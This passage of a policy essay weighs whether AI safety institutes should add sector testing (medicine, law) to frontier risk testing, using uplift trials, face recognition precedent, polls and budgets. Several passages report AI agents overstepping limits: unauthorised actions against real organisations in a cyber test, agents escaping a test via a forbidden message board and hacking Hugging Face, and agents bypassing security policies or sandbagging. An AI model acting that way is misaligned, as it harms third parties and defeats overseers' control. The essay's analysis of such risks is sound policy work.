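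A defender of frontier testing can accept all this and reply that a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous in any product. An attacker will look for the product with the weakest safeguards, or use an open-weight model on its own. In its cyber tests, the AI Security Institute has given models internet access and turned off developers' filters to find the most they can do, even though the public doesn't get models in that form.

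This answers the worry about products well, but it leaves out the user. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon depends on what people can do with it, so testing the model alone may give the wrong answer. The AI Security Institute has found that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this skill helps beginners in a real laboratory.

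In one study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the production of a virus. About half could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off, while the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

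The trial had only nine successes, too few to rule out that AI more than doubled people's chances of succeeding. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. The models date from mid-2025, so later ones may help more. Still, people relying on the models' benchmark scores would probably have expected a much bigger effect. Frontier tests, like medical ones, can therefore be poor predictors of what happens outside the test.

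Test conditions may matter less for cyberattacks by AI agents, since no beginner has to carry out the model's advice, but they still matter for loss of control. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Records of how agents behave in ordinary jobs would help show whether the danger extends to the products people use.

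### What sector work would supply

Real use reveals failures that tests miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and found that systems with strong scores often were not reliably useful. The 28 cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

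An institute would see such failures only if its sector work involved products in use. If it just published guidance on how to test medical chatbots, its staff might never read a patient's conversation with one. Hospitals and companies hold those records and may be unable to share them. The institute would learn much more from field trials or incident reports.

Expert reference answers are easier to get for sector work, and an institute doesn't have to commission them. OpenAI developed HealthBench, a test of healthcare conversations, with 262 doctors in 60 countries. Inspect Evals has a version that runs on Inspect, the British institute's testing software.

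*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that testers cannot predict what users will type next from past conversations alone, because that also depends on the model's replies, the interface design and the user's task. A new version of a chatbot may change how people talk to it. Narrow uses are easier to predict, but the same paper cites 2018 research in which pneumonia-detection software performed differently across hospitals.

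### What carries over to frontier tests

The best-documented spillover has gone from frontier testing to everyday uses. Britain's AI Security Institute built Inspect to test frontier models. By June 2026, Inspect had more than 240 contributors and a companion library of over 200 ready-made tests, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months. The institute has also helped CAISI adopt its tools for running agents in isolation. A hospital that runs HealthBench on Inspect benefits from Britain's spending on security, even though the institute has written no medical standard.

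There is little direct evidence that sector work improves frontier tests, but trials with human participants are a plausible example of how it could. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung describe the British institute's uplift studies, whose participants include novices and computer science students, as "akin to randomised control trials". Staff who had run a medical trial like the one at Oxford would have practice in recruiting volunteers, defining success beforehand and keeping the control group away from AI. Even after Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on their control group's computers, four of its 76 members reported using them occasionally.

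*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of problems that affect both kinds of trial, including unrepresentative volunteers, short artificial tasks and AI systems that change quickly. It advises treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration. An institute therefore needs to run trials repeatedly, which is easier with everyday medical questions than with virology.

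Statistical methods carry over too. Because so few people finished the laboratory tasks, Hong and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which combines results from several tasks to give a steadier estimate for each. A medical tester with only 30 cases in each language could do the same. But the British institute has already published a tool for this kind of modelling, and a method for checking automated graders, without a medical remit. Sector work may be a good way to develop such methods, but it is not the only one.

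The same argument applies to testing agents and catching them when they cheat. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators need to read the record of what an agent did as well as its score. An agent may get the right result by bypassing a security policy or skipping a confirmation it should have requested from the user. Either shortcut could be taken by an accounting agent or an agent in a hacking test. Staff who had read records from both kinds of agent would probably recognise more kinds of cheating.

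Everyday tasks can also stand in for dangerous ones. In the ARIA pilot, people tried to make the television application reveal endings, which represented dangerous or private information. Researchers can publish every detail of such an experiment, but Ilott and Leung note that the British institute cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

Other parts of frontier testing have no real equivalent in sector work. Doctors and lawyers do not usually know which steps a group trying to build a weapon would fail at, and much of what security agencies know about this is secret. Testing a product in the form patients use also gives staff no practice in drawing out hidden abilities or in detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In 2025 the British institute compared ten methods for detecting it.

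### The face recognition precedent

NIST has tested face recognition software for about two decades, and its programme is the closest precedent for a government body becoming an authority on a commercial AI technology. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and its operator sets the threshold above which the pair counts as a match. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. NIST measures both kinds of error in one-to-one checks, such as unlocking a phone, and in database searches.

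*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from American police, visa, immigration and border records. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In good-quality immigration photographs, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, and a few highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference between groups.

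Knowing how people operate the software helped NIST find the larger difference, which was in false positives. Most systems apply one threshold to everyone, but most academic studies had held the false positive rate constant and compared false negatives, which hid how much false positives vary at a single threshold.

In other ways, NIST's tests were like the model tests that the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised. Many of the algorithms were prototypes rather than finished products. In a police investigation, the software may return 50 candidates for an officer to review, so the result depends largely on the officer. Grother and colleagues did not study human reviewers, and they advised owners to test their systems on their own images.

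The programme did build lasting expertise, which the Policing Project, an American research group, describes as "unrivaled". NIST set no pass level, but the Code of Virginia now requires face recognition algorithms used by police to have achieved at least 98% true positives in a NIST test, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The state had approved 15 algorithms by August 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*.

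Virginia's rule also shows how a good measurement can become a questionable standard. The true positive rate measures how often software misses a match, but not how often it matches the wrong person, which is where Grother and colleagues found the largest differences between groups. The requirement for minimal variation might cover false positives, but it sets no numerical limit. An algorithm also needs to reach a 98% true positive rate on only one relevant dataset. Here too, the version in use may differ from the one tested, because NIST tests only periodically, while the Virginia State Police (2024) reported that routine maintenance updates its algorithm automatically.

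Because there was no official pass level, people could also interpret the 2019 findings as they liked. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, said they confirmed that the technology works far better across racial groups than many reports had suggested.

The comparison with medical or legal advice is limited because a face test has a simple right answer, which is whether two photographs show the same person. NIST could therefore grade millions of comparisons automatically and measure very rare errors, whereas a legal tester may have only a few hundred questions. Developers also gave NIST their algorithms to run, but a chatbot usually stays on its maker's servers and may change at any time. NIST's record is therefore stronger evidence that an institute could become expert in testing software that reads scans than in testing open-ended medical advice. The laboratory that tested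 face recognition also ran the ARIA pilot, so some of its expertise may have carried over to testing chatbots. Any effect on tests for weapons or cyberattacks is harder to trace.

### Whether the gain exceeds that of direct work

No institute appears to have compared how much sector work and direct frontier work improve its frontier tests. A medical chatbot trial and a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues both teach staff how to run trials, but the laboratory trial also produces evidence about biological risk. The chatbot trial would therefore have to teach staff far more about method to be the better choice.

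Sector work might make institutes better at testing, because everyday errors are common and safe to study. By contrast, Hong and colleagues scheduled 39 four-hour sessions for each of 153 people, nearly 24,000 hours in total, and only nine people completed the core sequence. In the Oxford trial, errors were common enough for the researchers to show that simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones. That is a useful warning to anyone who hopes to replace human novices with simulated ones in a weapons test. But the British institute could learn this from the Oxford paper. It would need to run its own trials only to gain the practical skills that papers do not convey.

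The benefit to frontier testing probably also shrinks with each project. An institute could learn a great deal about testing from its first trial with patients, but a twentieth, in another branch of medicine, would mostly teach it about that branch. National standards would require the twentieth trial and many more. Someone who values accurate medical advice for its own sake may still want those trials. For someone who cares only about frontier risks, the argument supports at most a few projects, chosen for what they teach about testing. One could be a trial of an AI tool used by civil servants, much as the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested in 2024. The British institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, so it could probably recruit the users without negotiating with a hospital or a bank.

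## The argument that sector work earns public support

Sector work might win an institute public support even if it taught the staff little about frontier tests. People ask chatbots about their health, savings and legal problems, but hardly anyone has seen a frontier risk test or would know if one had protected them. An institute that made chatbots' answers to such questions more accurate might have more defenders when a new minister or a tight budget threatened it.

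The benefit to the institute is often called "legitimacy", which can mean legal authority, public trust or political durability. Legal authority is a right granted by law, such as the right to stop the sale of a product. Public trust is people's belief that the institute is competent and on their side. Political durability is the ability to survive a change of government or a round of cuts. A body can have some of these without the others. Most tax offices have legal authority and durability without being much liked, and a government can close a body that people like.

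### How sector work might help

Only a legislature can give an institute legal authority. At most, popular sector work might make legislators more willing to act, and so far they have been slow to follow public opinion on AI. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed 2,911 British adults in December 2025 for *UK Compass*, and found that 85% supported stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% preferred voluntary guidelines. Britain's institute still has no legal right to examine a model. In the United States, 65% of likely voters in a June 2026 poll wanted companies to submit their most advanced models for government review, and 22% preferred a voluntary system. Compliance with the executive order that the White House issued that month was voluntary.

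The argument that sector work would increase public trust is stronger. DSIT, Britain's science department at the time, surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026 (DSIT, 2026). They most often named easier access to information or advice as a benefit of AI (47%), and 74% were concerned that the information might be inaccurate. An institute that measured accuracy would be working on a problem most people already recognise.

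Trusted standards might also help adoption. In *Great (public) expectations*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Parker (2025) argues that AI should be "safe before sale" because public confidence would make it easier to deploy. This is plausible for a hospital that is holding back because it cannot judge a product. It is less convincing for individuals, since 59% of adults in the DSIT survey had used generative AI in the previous three months despite widespread worry about accuracy. In a June 2026 King's College London survey of 2,055 UK adults, the most common reason people gave for limiting their use was data privacy, security and compliance (29%), which an accuracy standard would not address.

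Some users may already trust AI too much. The Safe AI Campaign's poll of 2,010 adults, *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), found that 83% of AI users considered AI's answers mostly or highly reliable and 29% had asked it for health advice. A good standard might lead some of them to rely on AI less, which would benefit public safety but disappoint a government that wanted more adoption.

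Whether sector work protects an institute politically depends on whether people know the institute did it. Only 9% of the Australians in the same poll had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. The government had announced both only recently, so older institutes may be better known. But a patient who avoids a wrong dose because of a better test will probably never learn who wrote the test. Hospitals, banks and insurers that use an institute's methods would know who wrote them, and they can lobby. If sector work does protect an institute from cuts, it will probably be because of these organisations rather than patients.

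### What people want government to do

The most detailed British evidence is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents run with the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024. In it, 88% thought that companies should not be the only ones able to halt an AI product that might do the public "serious harm", and that it was important for the government or a regulator to be able to do so too. Respondents were also asked about powers to monitor risks, develop safety standards and obtain safety information from developers. More than 75% thought it "very important" for the government or regulators to have such powers.

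Advocates sometimes overstate these answers. Ruani cites the survey in calling for health standards and reports that three quarters of the public want regulators, "not companies", in charge of oversight. But the question was whether companies alone should have these powers. When the researchers asked who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, an independent regulator and the companies that develop it each got 58%.

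"Serious harm" could cover both a chatbot that sends asthma patients home and a model that helps someone build a weapon, so both sides of the debate over the institutes' remit can cite the 88% figure. Most institutes also lack the power to stop a product. The finding is better evidence that people want a regulator than that they want voluntary standards from a technical body.

The public's view of accuracy is more complicated than the 74% in the DSIT survey suggests. When the Ada Lovelace and Turing researchers told people that AI could make decisions faster and more accurately than humans, but that those decisions could not always be explained, only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation. The question was about automated decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, and a person who asks a chatbot about a drug dose might rank accuracy higher. But an institute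 that published only an error rate for a lending tool would leave out something most people want to know.

On 24–28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 American adults more directly what the government should prioritise, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise human control. None of the six priorities that Ortutay and Sanders describe concerned the accuracy of AI's answers, so the poll cannot show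 how accuracy would have ranked.

The format of the question strongly affected the answers in the Safe AI Campaign's poll. When pollsters offered a list of worries, 81% of Australians were very or moderately concerned about "unreliable or biased outputs", one of the highest figures on the list. When asked to name the biggest risk in their own words, 6% mentioned errors or unreliable answers. Similarly, 68% were concerned about loss of control when it was listed (worded as AI "becoming conscious" and surpassing human control), while 10% named it unprompted. Jobs were the most common unprompted answer, at 22%, and an AI safety institute can do little about jobs.

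Experts' worries are just as varied. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked 4,260 AI researchers what one thing worried them most. Three percent named existential risk, 4% named performance problems such as invented answers, and another 4% named alignment and control. When researchers and the British public chose from a list of harms, both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. These answers predate the most capable recent models, and opinion about loss of control may have changed a great deal since.

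None of these pollsters asked people to choose between frontier tests and accuracy standards. That would be a useful question, especially if the pollsters explained that the same experts would have to do both.

### The renaming of 2025 as a test of the argument

Britain's experience counts against the idea that work on everyday harms protects an institute politically. When Rishi Sunak set up the country's AI safety institute in 2023, he wanted it to explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute and removed bias from its remit, but kept its security work.

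Critics objected at once when the government explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" by the cut and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

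Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, welcomed signs that the safety institute might investigate the risks of using frontier AI in defence, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to systems being cleared before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships". An institute could meet this criticism by testing military systems more rigorously and staying independent of the companies that make them, without doing any work on bias or medical advice.

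The government replied that little had changed. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". But Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had explicitly addressed societal questions and invited grant applications on them, including on whether AI might reinforce bias in transport or emergency services.

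This episode counts against the simplest version of the argument. Societal work did not protect the institute. Ministers disowned it, whereas the security work had already survived a change of governing party in 2024. But the societal research had only just begun, so it had not had time to win support from hospitals or patients. Ministers also made the change in the same week that Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration on AI at the Paris summit, and Meyer saw it as part of a British effort to align with the Trump administration. A health standard might have fared better, because that administration's hostility to diversity programmes made bias an especially awkward subject.

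### Whether accuracy is safer ground than bias

Accuracy does look less partisan. Most voters in every party want a chatbot to recommend the correct dose, and CAISI has started its project on healthcare, finance and education under a president who campaigned against Biden-style regulation. The project is about adoption, which suggests that sector work is easiest to defend when its sponsors can present it as help for business.

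AI rules in general also have bipartisan support. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a February–March survey of 1,330 Americans, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Gallup found that 80% of American adults, including 79% of Republicans, would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. But the pollsters did not ask which rules people wanted, and agreement tends to shrink when rules become specific.

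An accuracy standard needs reference answers, and some are political. A test of health advice would have to cover vaccines and abortion, and successive administrations may disagree on both. In law, a chatbot that correctly explains how to claim asylum or challenge an eviction could anger a minister. An institute could avoid such questions, but then its standard would leave out some of the advice people most need.

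Testers also take up bias again as soon as they report results by group, which a good standard must require. If an institute reported that a triage chatbot missed 2% of emergencies among white patients and 6% among Black patients, it would be working on bias, whatever its remit called the work. Britain's institute could probably defend such a report as patient safety work, though Kyle's instruction not to "focus on" bias would give its critics an easy objection.

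People also distrust AI's fairness more than its accuracy. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 American citizens in March and April, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, while 32% trusted it that much to make unbiased decisions. An institute that avoided the subject of bias to stay out of politics would leave the larger of these two sources of distrust unaddressed. British attitudes to AI and its regulation also vary with political orientation, according to Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), so even a purely technical standard may not look neutral to everyone.

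Accuracy standards may arouse less opposition among voters than work on bias does, but more in industry. Failing a standard can keep a developer's product out of hospitals, which is worse for the developer than the embarrassment a bias report may cause. The firms that fail will have money and lawyers to fight the standard, and ministers already find their argument about innovation attractive.

### Frontier work has supporters of its own

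Polls from 2026 give good reason to doubt that frontier testing is too remote from people's lives to attract support, as the argument for sector work assumes. In June, AIPI, an American advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about letting government experts test advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons (*AI Toplines*, 2026). After reading arguments on both sides, 59% were in favour and 23% against. Support was 65% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. In the same poll, 84% agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, but the question asserted that the risk was serious, so this figure deserves less weight.

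Frontier tests may also build trust. Nine in ten Australians said that compulsory tests of frontier systems, independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection would increase their trust in AI (Noetel, 2026).

Events have built even more support for work on frontier risks than polls have. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how governments dropped the word "safety" in 2025, then returned to the subject after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software flaws by itself, in April 2026. A US administration committed to deregulation briefly considered a formal review before release, and CAISI signed new testing agreements. The American state laws and bills that CSIS examined also focus on catastrophes. They set thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, so a death caused by a chatbot's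 bad advice on asthma would fall far below them.

The midterm elections of November 2026 are weaker evidence. Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Still, campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well, the industry's groups did poorly, and Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, described campaigns about job losses, utility bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots. None of these is a frontier risk in the usual sense, and only children's use of chatbots is close to the reliability of advice. Voters seem to want someone to control AI companies, and frontier testers benefit from this even though they didn't cause it.

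In Britain, the institute gained a prominence few technical bodies have when it warned the prime minister about loss of control, nearly two years after it stopped working on bias. *UK Compass* found, however, that respondents feared biological weapons but thought them less likely than lost privacy or the replacement of low-paid jobs. Support that depends on alarming events could fade after a few quiet years, whereas people will keep asking chatbots about their health. Sector work might protect against that loss of support, though neither institute seems to lack political reasons to exist at present.

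### Endorsements that fail, and dependence on industry

An institute could also lose trust by doing sector work. Suppose it certified a triage chatbot that gave dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations. At a million conversations a day, the chatbot would give 100 dangerous answers daily with the government's approval. It might still be safer than the search engine people would otherwise use, but most of the patients it helped wouldn't know it, while those it harmed could be identified. The institute would be blamed even if it had no power to withdraw the product.

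The danger depends on what the institute publishes. NIST reports error rates for face recognition software without declaring any algorithm fit for use, so when a police force makes a wrongful arrest, NIST can point out that it never approved the system. An institute that published error rates for medical chatbots, with the version and date of each test, would have some of the same protection. But hospitals would probably advertise their products as "government tested", which would weaken that protection.

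Frontier testers run a similar risk. If an institute examined a model and someone later used it to attack a power grid, few people would remember that the institute had never called the model safe. Khlaaf's fear of superficial scrutiny applies to frontier testing as much as to medicine.

Dependence on industry is already a problem for public trust. The British government announced a partnership with Anthropic to improve public services on the same day that it recast the institute as the AI Security Institute, which has since expanded its research collaboration with Google DeepMind. Such arrangements are practical because the companies have the models. But 84% of people in a British survey feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest when regulating AI, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*.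 In *UK Compass*, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. An institute that can test companies only with their permission is poorly placed to ease these doubts.

Some sector work would make an institute less dependent on AI companies. Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot and ask it medical questions, so an institute could test the finished product without its maker's help. Publishing results that the maker disliked would convincingly show the institute's independence. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make both the popular chatbots and the frontier models. A company that had just read a damning official report on its health advice might be slower to hand over its next model for a test of biological risks.

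## The argument that sector work diverts scarce expertise

The main argument for a narrow remit is that people who can test frontier AI are too scarce to assign to anything else. It rests on four claims: few people can run frontier risk tests, and governments struggle to hire them; the risks are severe and near; no other public body can do the work; and a wider remit would draw on the same people, money and leadership attention.

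The scarcity of frontier testers is a reason to avoid sector work only if that work would draw on the same people or money as frontier testing.

### What the institutes have to spend

CAISI is small. For fiscal year 2026, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to the congressional statement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The $55 million sometimes given as CAISI's budget covers all of NIST's AI work. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the final sum for that work at $56 million. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) shows that NIST's budget office counts $11 million for CAISI.

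The British institute has about eight times as much funding as CAISI, according to ABC News, which implies roughly $80 million a year. The £100 million often cited in such comparisons was the institute's initial funding. In September 2026 a Cabinet Office spokesperson called the institute the "best-funded, best-resourced" of its kind in the world, AJ Bell reported.

Almost everyone who has estimated CAISI's funding needs thinks it should have more money. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered a modest increase for fiscal year 2027, and the president asked for a larger one. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors legislation to establish CAISI in law, said in January that it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The most detailed plan is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced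 AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo that uses figures from mid-2025.

| Source of the figure | Amount per year for CAISI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2026 | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| House appropriators, 2027 | Up to $15 million | Committee recommendation |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Draft law |
| President's budget, 2027 | $27–28 million | Request |
| Enlarged centre | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Think-tank proposal |
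| Representative Obernolte | About $100 million | Estimate of need |

The 2027 spending bills were still before Congress in November, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026). The draft law would authorise the $20 million but not provide it, so Congress would have to approve the money each year.

The enlarged centre would cost so much partly because of security. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants a computing facility that is cut off from outside networks and could withstand attacks by hostile states. It might need only 128 to 512 chips. The centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff and focus on large-scale risks. Even its lowest yearly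 cost is more than six times what CAISI received for 2026, so a supporter of a narrow remit can fairly argue that CAISI should close this funding gap before it takes on medicine.

### How scarce the people are

The evidence that governments struggle to hire frontier testers is mostly indirect. The Federation of American Scientists wants special hiring powers, higher pay scales and retention bonuses so that CAISI can compete with AI companies for staff. The June 2026 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the usual federal rules on appointments and pay, though none could earn more than the vice president. The secretary would also have to report each year on any gaps in staff or talent.

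Lawmakers presumably wrote such provisions because they thought normal pay was not enough. But the provisions are not evidence of how many posts are vacant or how many good candidates turn down government jobs. Fifteen people would be between a tenth and a fifth of the technical staff planned for an enlarged centre, so the draft would at best solve a small part of the problem.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 posts for all its AI work in 2026, equivalent to 82 people working full time. Dividing $56 million by 82 gives about $680,000 per full-time post, including computing and other costs. At that average, CAISI's money would support about 15 people. This estimate is rough, since CAISI's posts may cost less than the average and other agencies may lend it staff, but it suggests that CAISI has few people to spare. A team of 15 may have only one person who understands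 a given kind of biological risk, and nobody could cover for that person during a year on a medical project.

The president's request would add 34 posts to NIST's AI work. If NIST can fill them, hiring is less of an obstacle, and money more of one, than people who make this argument assume. That would weaken the argument, because Congress can provide money faster than universities can train people.

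### How near the danger is

In 2026 AI agents acted beyond their instructions in ways that affected real organisations. In July, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through a message board they were not supposed to use, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In this letter, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked the AI minister whether companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The British institute also disclosed unauthorised actions by agents in one of its own tests.

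Companies have started to act on similar worries. On 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model so that researchers could strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic presumably takes the danger seriously, since it is postponing a valuable product.

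These events are good evidence that agents can escape their limits and do damage now, but weaker evidence about the worst outcomes, for which people still rely on judgement. AJ Bell reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one.

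If a few testers lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, they would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. That might well be more than the same testers could save by improving medical chatbots. But no one can measure an effect that small, and it could be zero if developers released their models regardless of what the testers found. The severity of extinction is therefore a reason to assign testers to it only to the extent that their work makes it less likely.

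The July incident happened during a test of OpenAI's agents, and a larger British or American institute might not have prevented it. Better containment at the company might have, and a reporting rule might have limited the damage. Institutes can help by developing ways to contain agents and by checking companies' precautions, but the case for giving them more testers depends on how much developers would change their practices in response.

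### The model that Britain did not get to test

In September 2026 the British institute had the staff to test a new model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, but lacked access to it. The institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release. Anthropic, however, excluded the institute from its pre-release evaluations for the first time, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described British fears that Washington would become the only place where governments reviewed frontier AI.

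Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation: "Because they're American companies." *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by then Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

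The British government announced on 12 October that it had kept its access after all. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. But he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement would last.

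For several weeks in this episode, lack of access limited what the institute could learn about the newest models, and another 20 testers would not have helped. If access often runs out before staff time does, moving a few people to sector work would set back frontier work less than the argument from scarcity implies. But somebody had to win the access back. Narayan reportedly lobbied for it, and leaders busy arguing with the makers of medical chatbots would have had less time, and perhaps less goodwill, for such negotiations.

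### Whether another public body could do it

Other public bodies already do parts of the work on frontier risks. In the United States, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies have secure computers and know things about weapons that CAISI's staff would struggle to learn. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that CAISI borrow computing from the Energy Department's laboratories until its own facility is ready. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre has long experience of real cyberattacks.

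Institutes have working relationships with developers and practice in drawing out what a model can do, both of which these agencies mostly lack. A weapons laboratory could build up both, but this would take time, and it would have to hire from the same small group of people. Another body could therefore do frontier testing, but probably none could take it over quickly.

An ally's institute is another possible substitute. If CAISI has tested a model for biological risks and shares the details, a British repeat adds less than the first test did, though it could catch a danger the first testers missed. The White House's request also showed that Britain cannot count on a foreign government to put British needs first.

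Security work also divides the available experts among more projects. Stan reported that in October Narayan set up a task force to protect British government systems from AI-driven attacks, after two pilots with frontier AI had found more than 1,000 possible weak spots. The task force will probably want some of the same people as the institute. If the government assigns experts to it, it accepts that frontier testing is not the only good use of their time.

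### How much frontier testing would suffer

Moving testers to sector work reduces an institute's capacity for frontier testing unless the remaining testers produce more. If an institute with 50 frontier testers moved 10 of them to medicine and law, the other 40 would have to produce at least 25% more, on average, to do the work of 50.

If an institute moves a share *s* of its testers to sector work, output per remaining tester must rise by *s*/(1 − *s*) to make up for the loss. The rise would be 11% if it moved a tenth of them, 43% for three tenths and 100% for half. It grows faster than the share moved because fewer people remain to cover for more who have left.

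The rise can come from new money that the sector work brings in, from spillover, or from both. Without new money, spillover would have to make each remaining tester a quarter more productive, so that four days' work achieved what five did before. The evidence on spillover gives little reason to expect a gain that large. A medical trial may teach staff to run better experiments with volunteers, but it won't make them a quarter faster at finding a model's hidden hacking skills.

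New money makes the target much easier to reach. Suppose the sector programme also pays for six new frontier testers who are as good as those who moved. The institute then has 46, which is equivalent to making each of the 40 who stayed 15% more productive, and spillover has to raise output by only about 9% more. If the programme pays for ten, the institute needs no spillover at all. At NIST's average of $680,000 per full-time post, ten replacements would cost about $6.8 million a year on top of the sector work. That is less than a tenth of the British institute's budget but more than half of CAISI's.

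Extra funding can replace diverted experts only if there are others to hire. If experts are as scarce as the argument claims, an institute might advertise ten posts and fill three. It could spend the remaining money on computing, software engineers or contracts with private testing firms. That would help if testers currently wait for computers or write their own tools, but it would do little to make up for a lack of people who know where an amateur trying to grow a virus would get stuck.

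Only gains that the sector work causes should count toward the 25% target. AI may soon do much of the routine testing, but if better tools double what every tester can do, they also double what the ten who left would have done had they stayed.

Timing also matters, because an institute loses the testers immediately, while new hires and new methods arrive later. Suppose output per remaining post stays the same in the first year and then rises by 10 percentage points of its original level each year. Frontier capacity would be 80% of its old level in the first year, then 88%, 96% and 104%. Over the four years, the institute would lose about a third of one year's work, mostly in the first two years. Someone who expects the greatest danger in those two years should therefore reject a plan that doesn't restore frontier capacity until the fourth.

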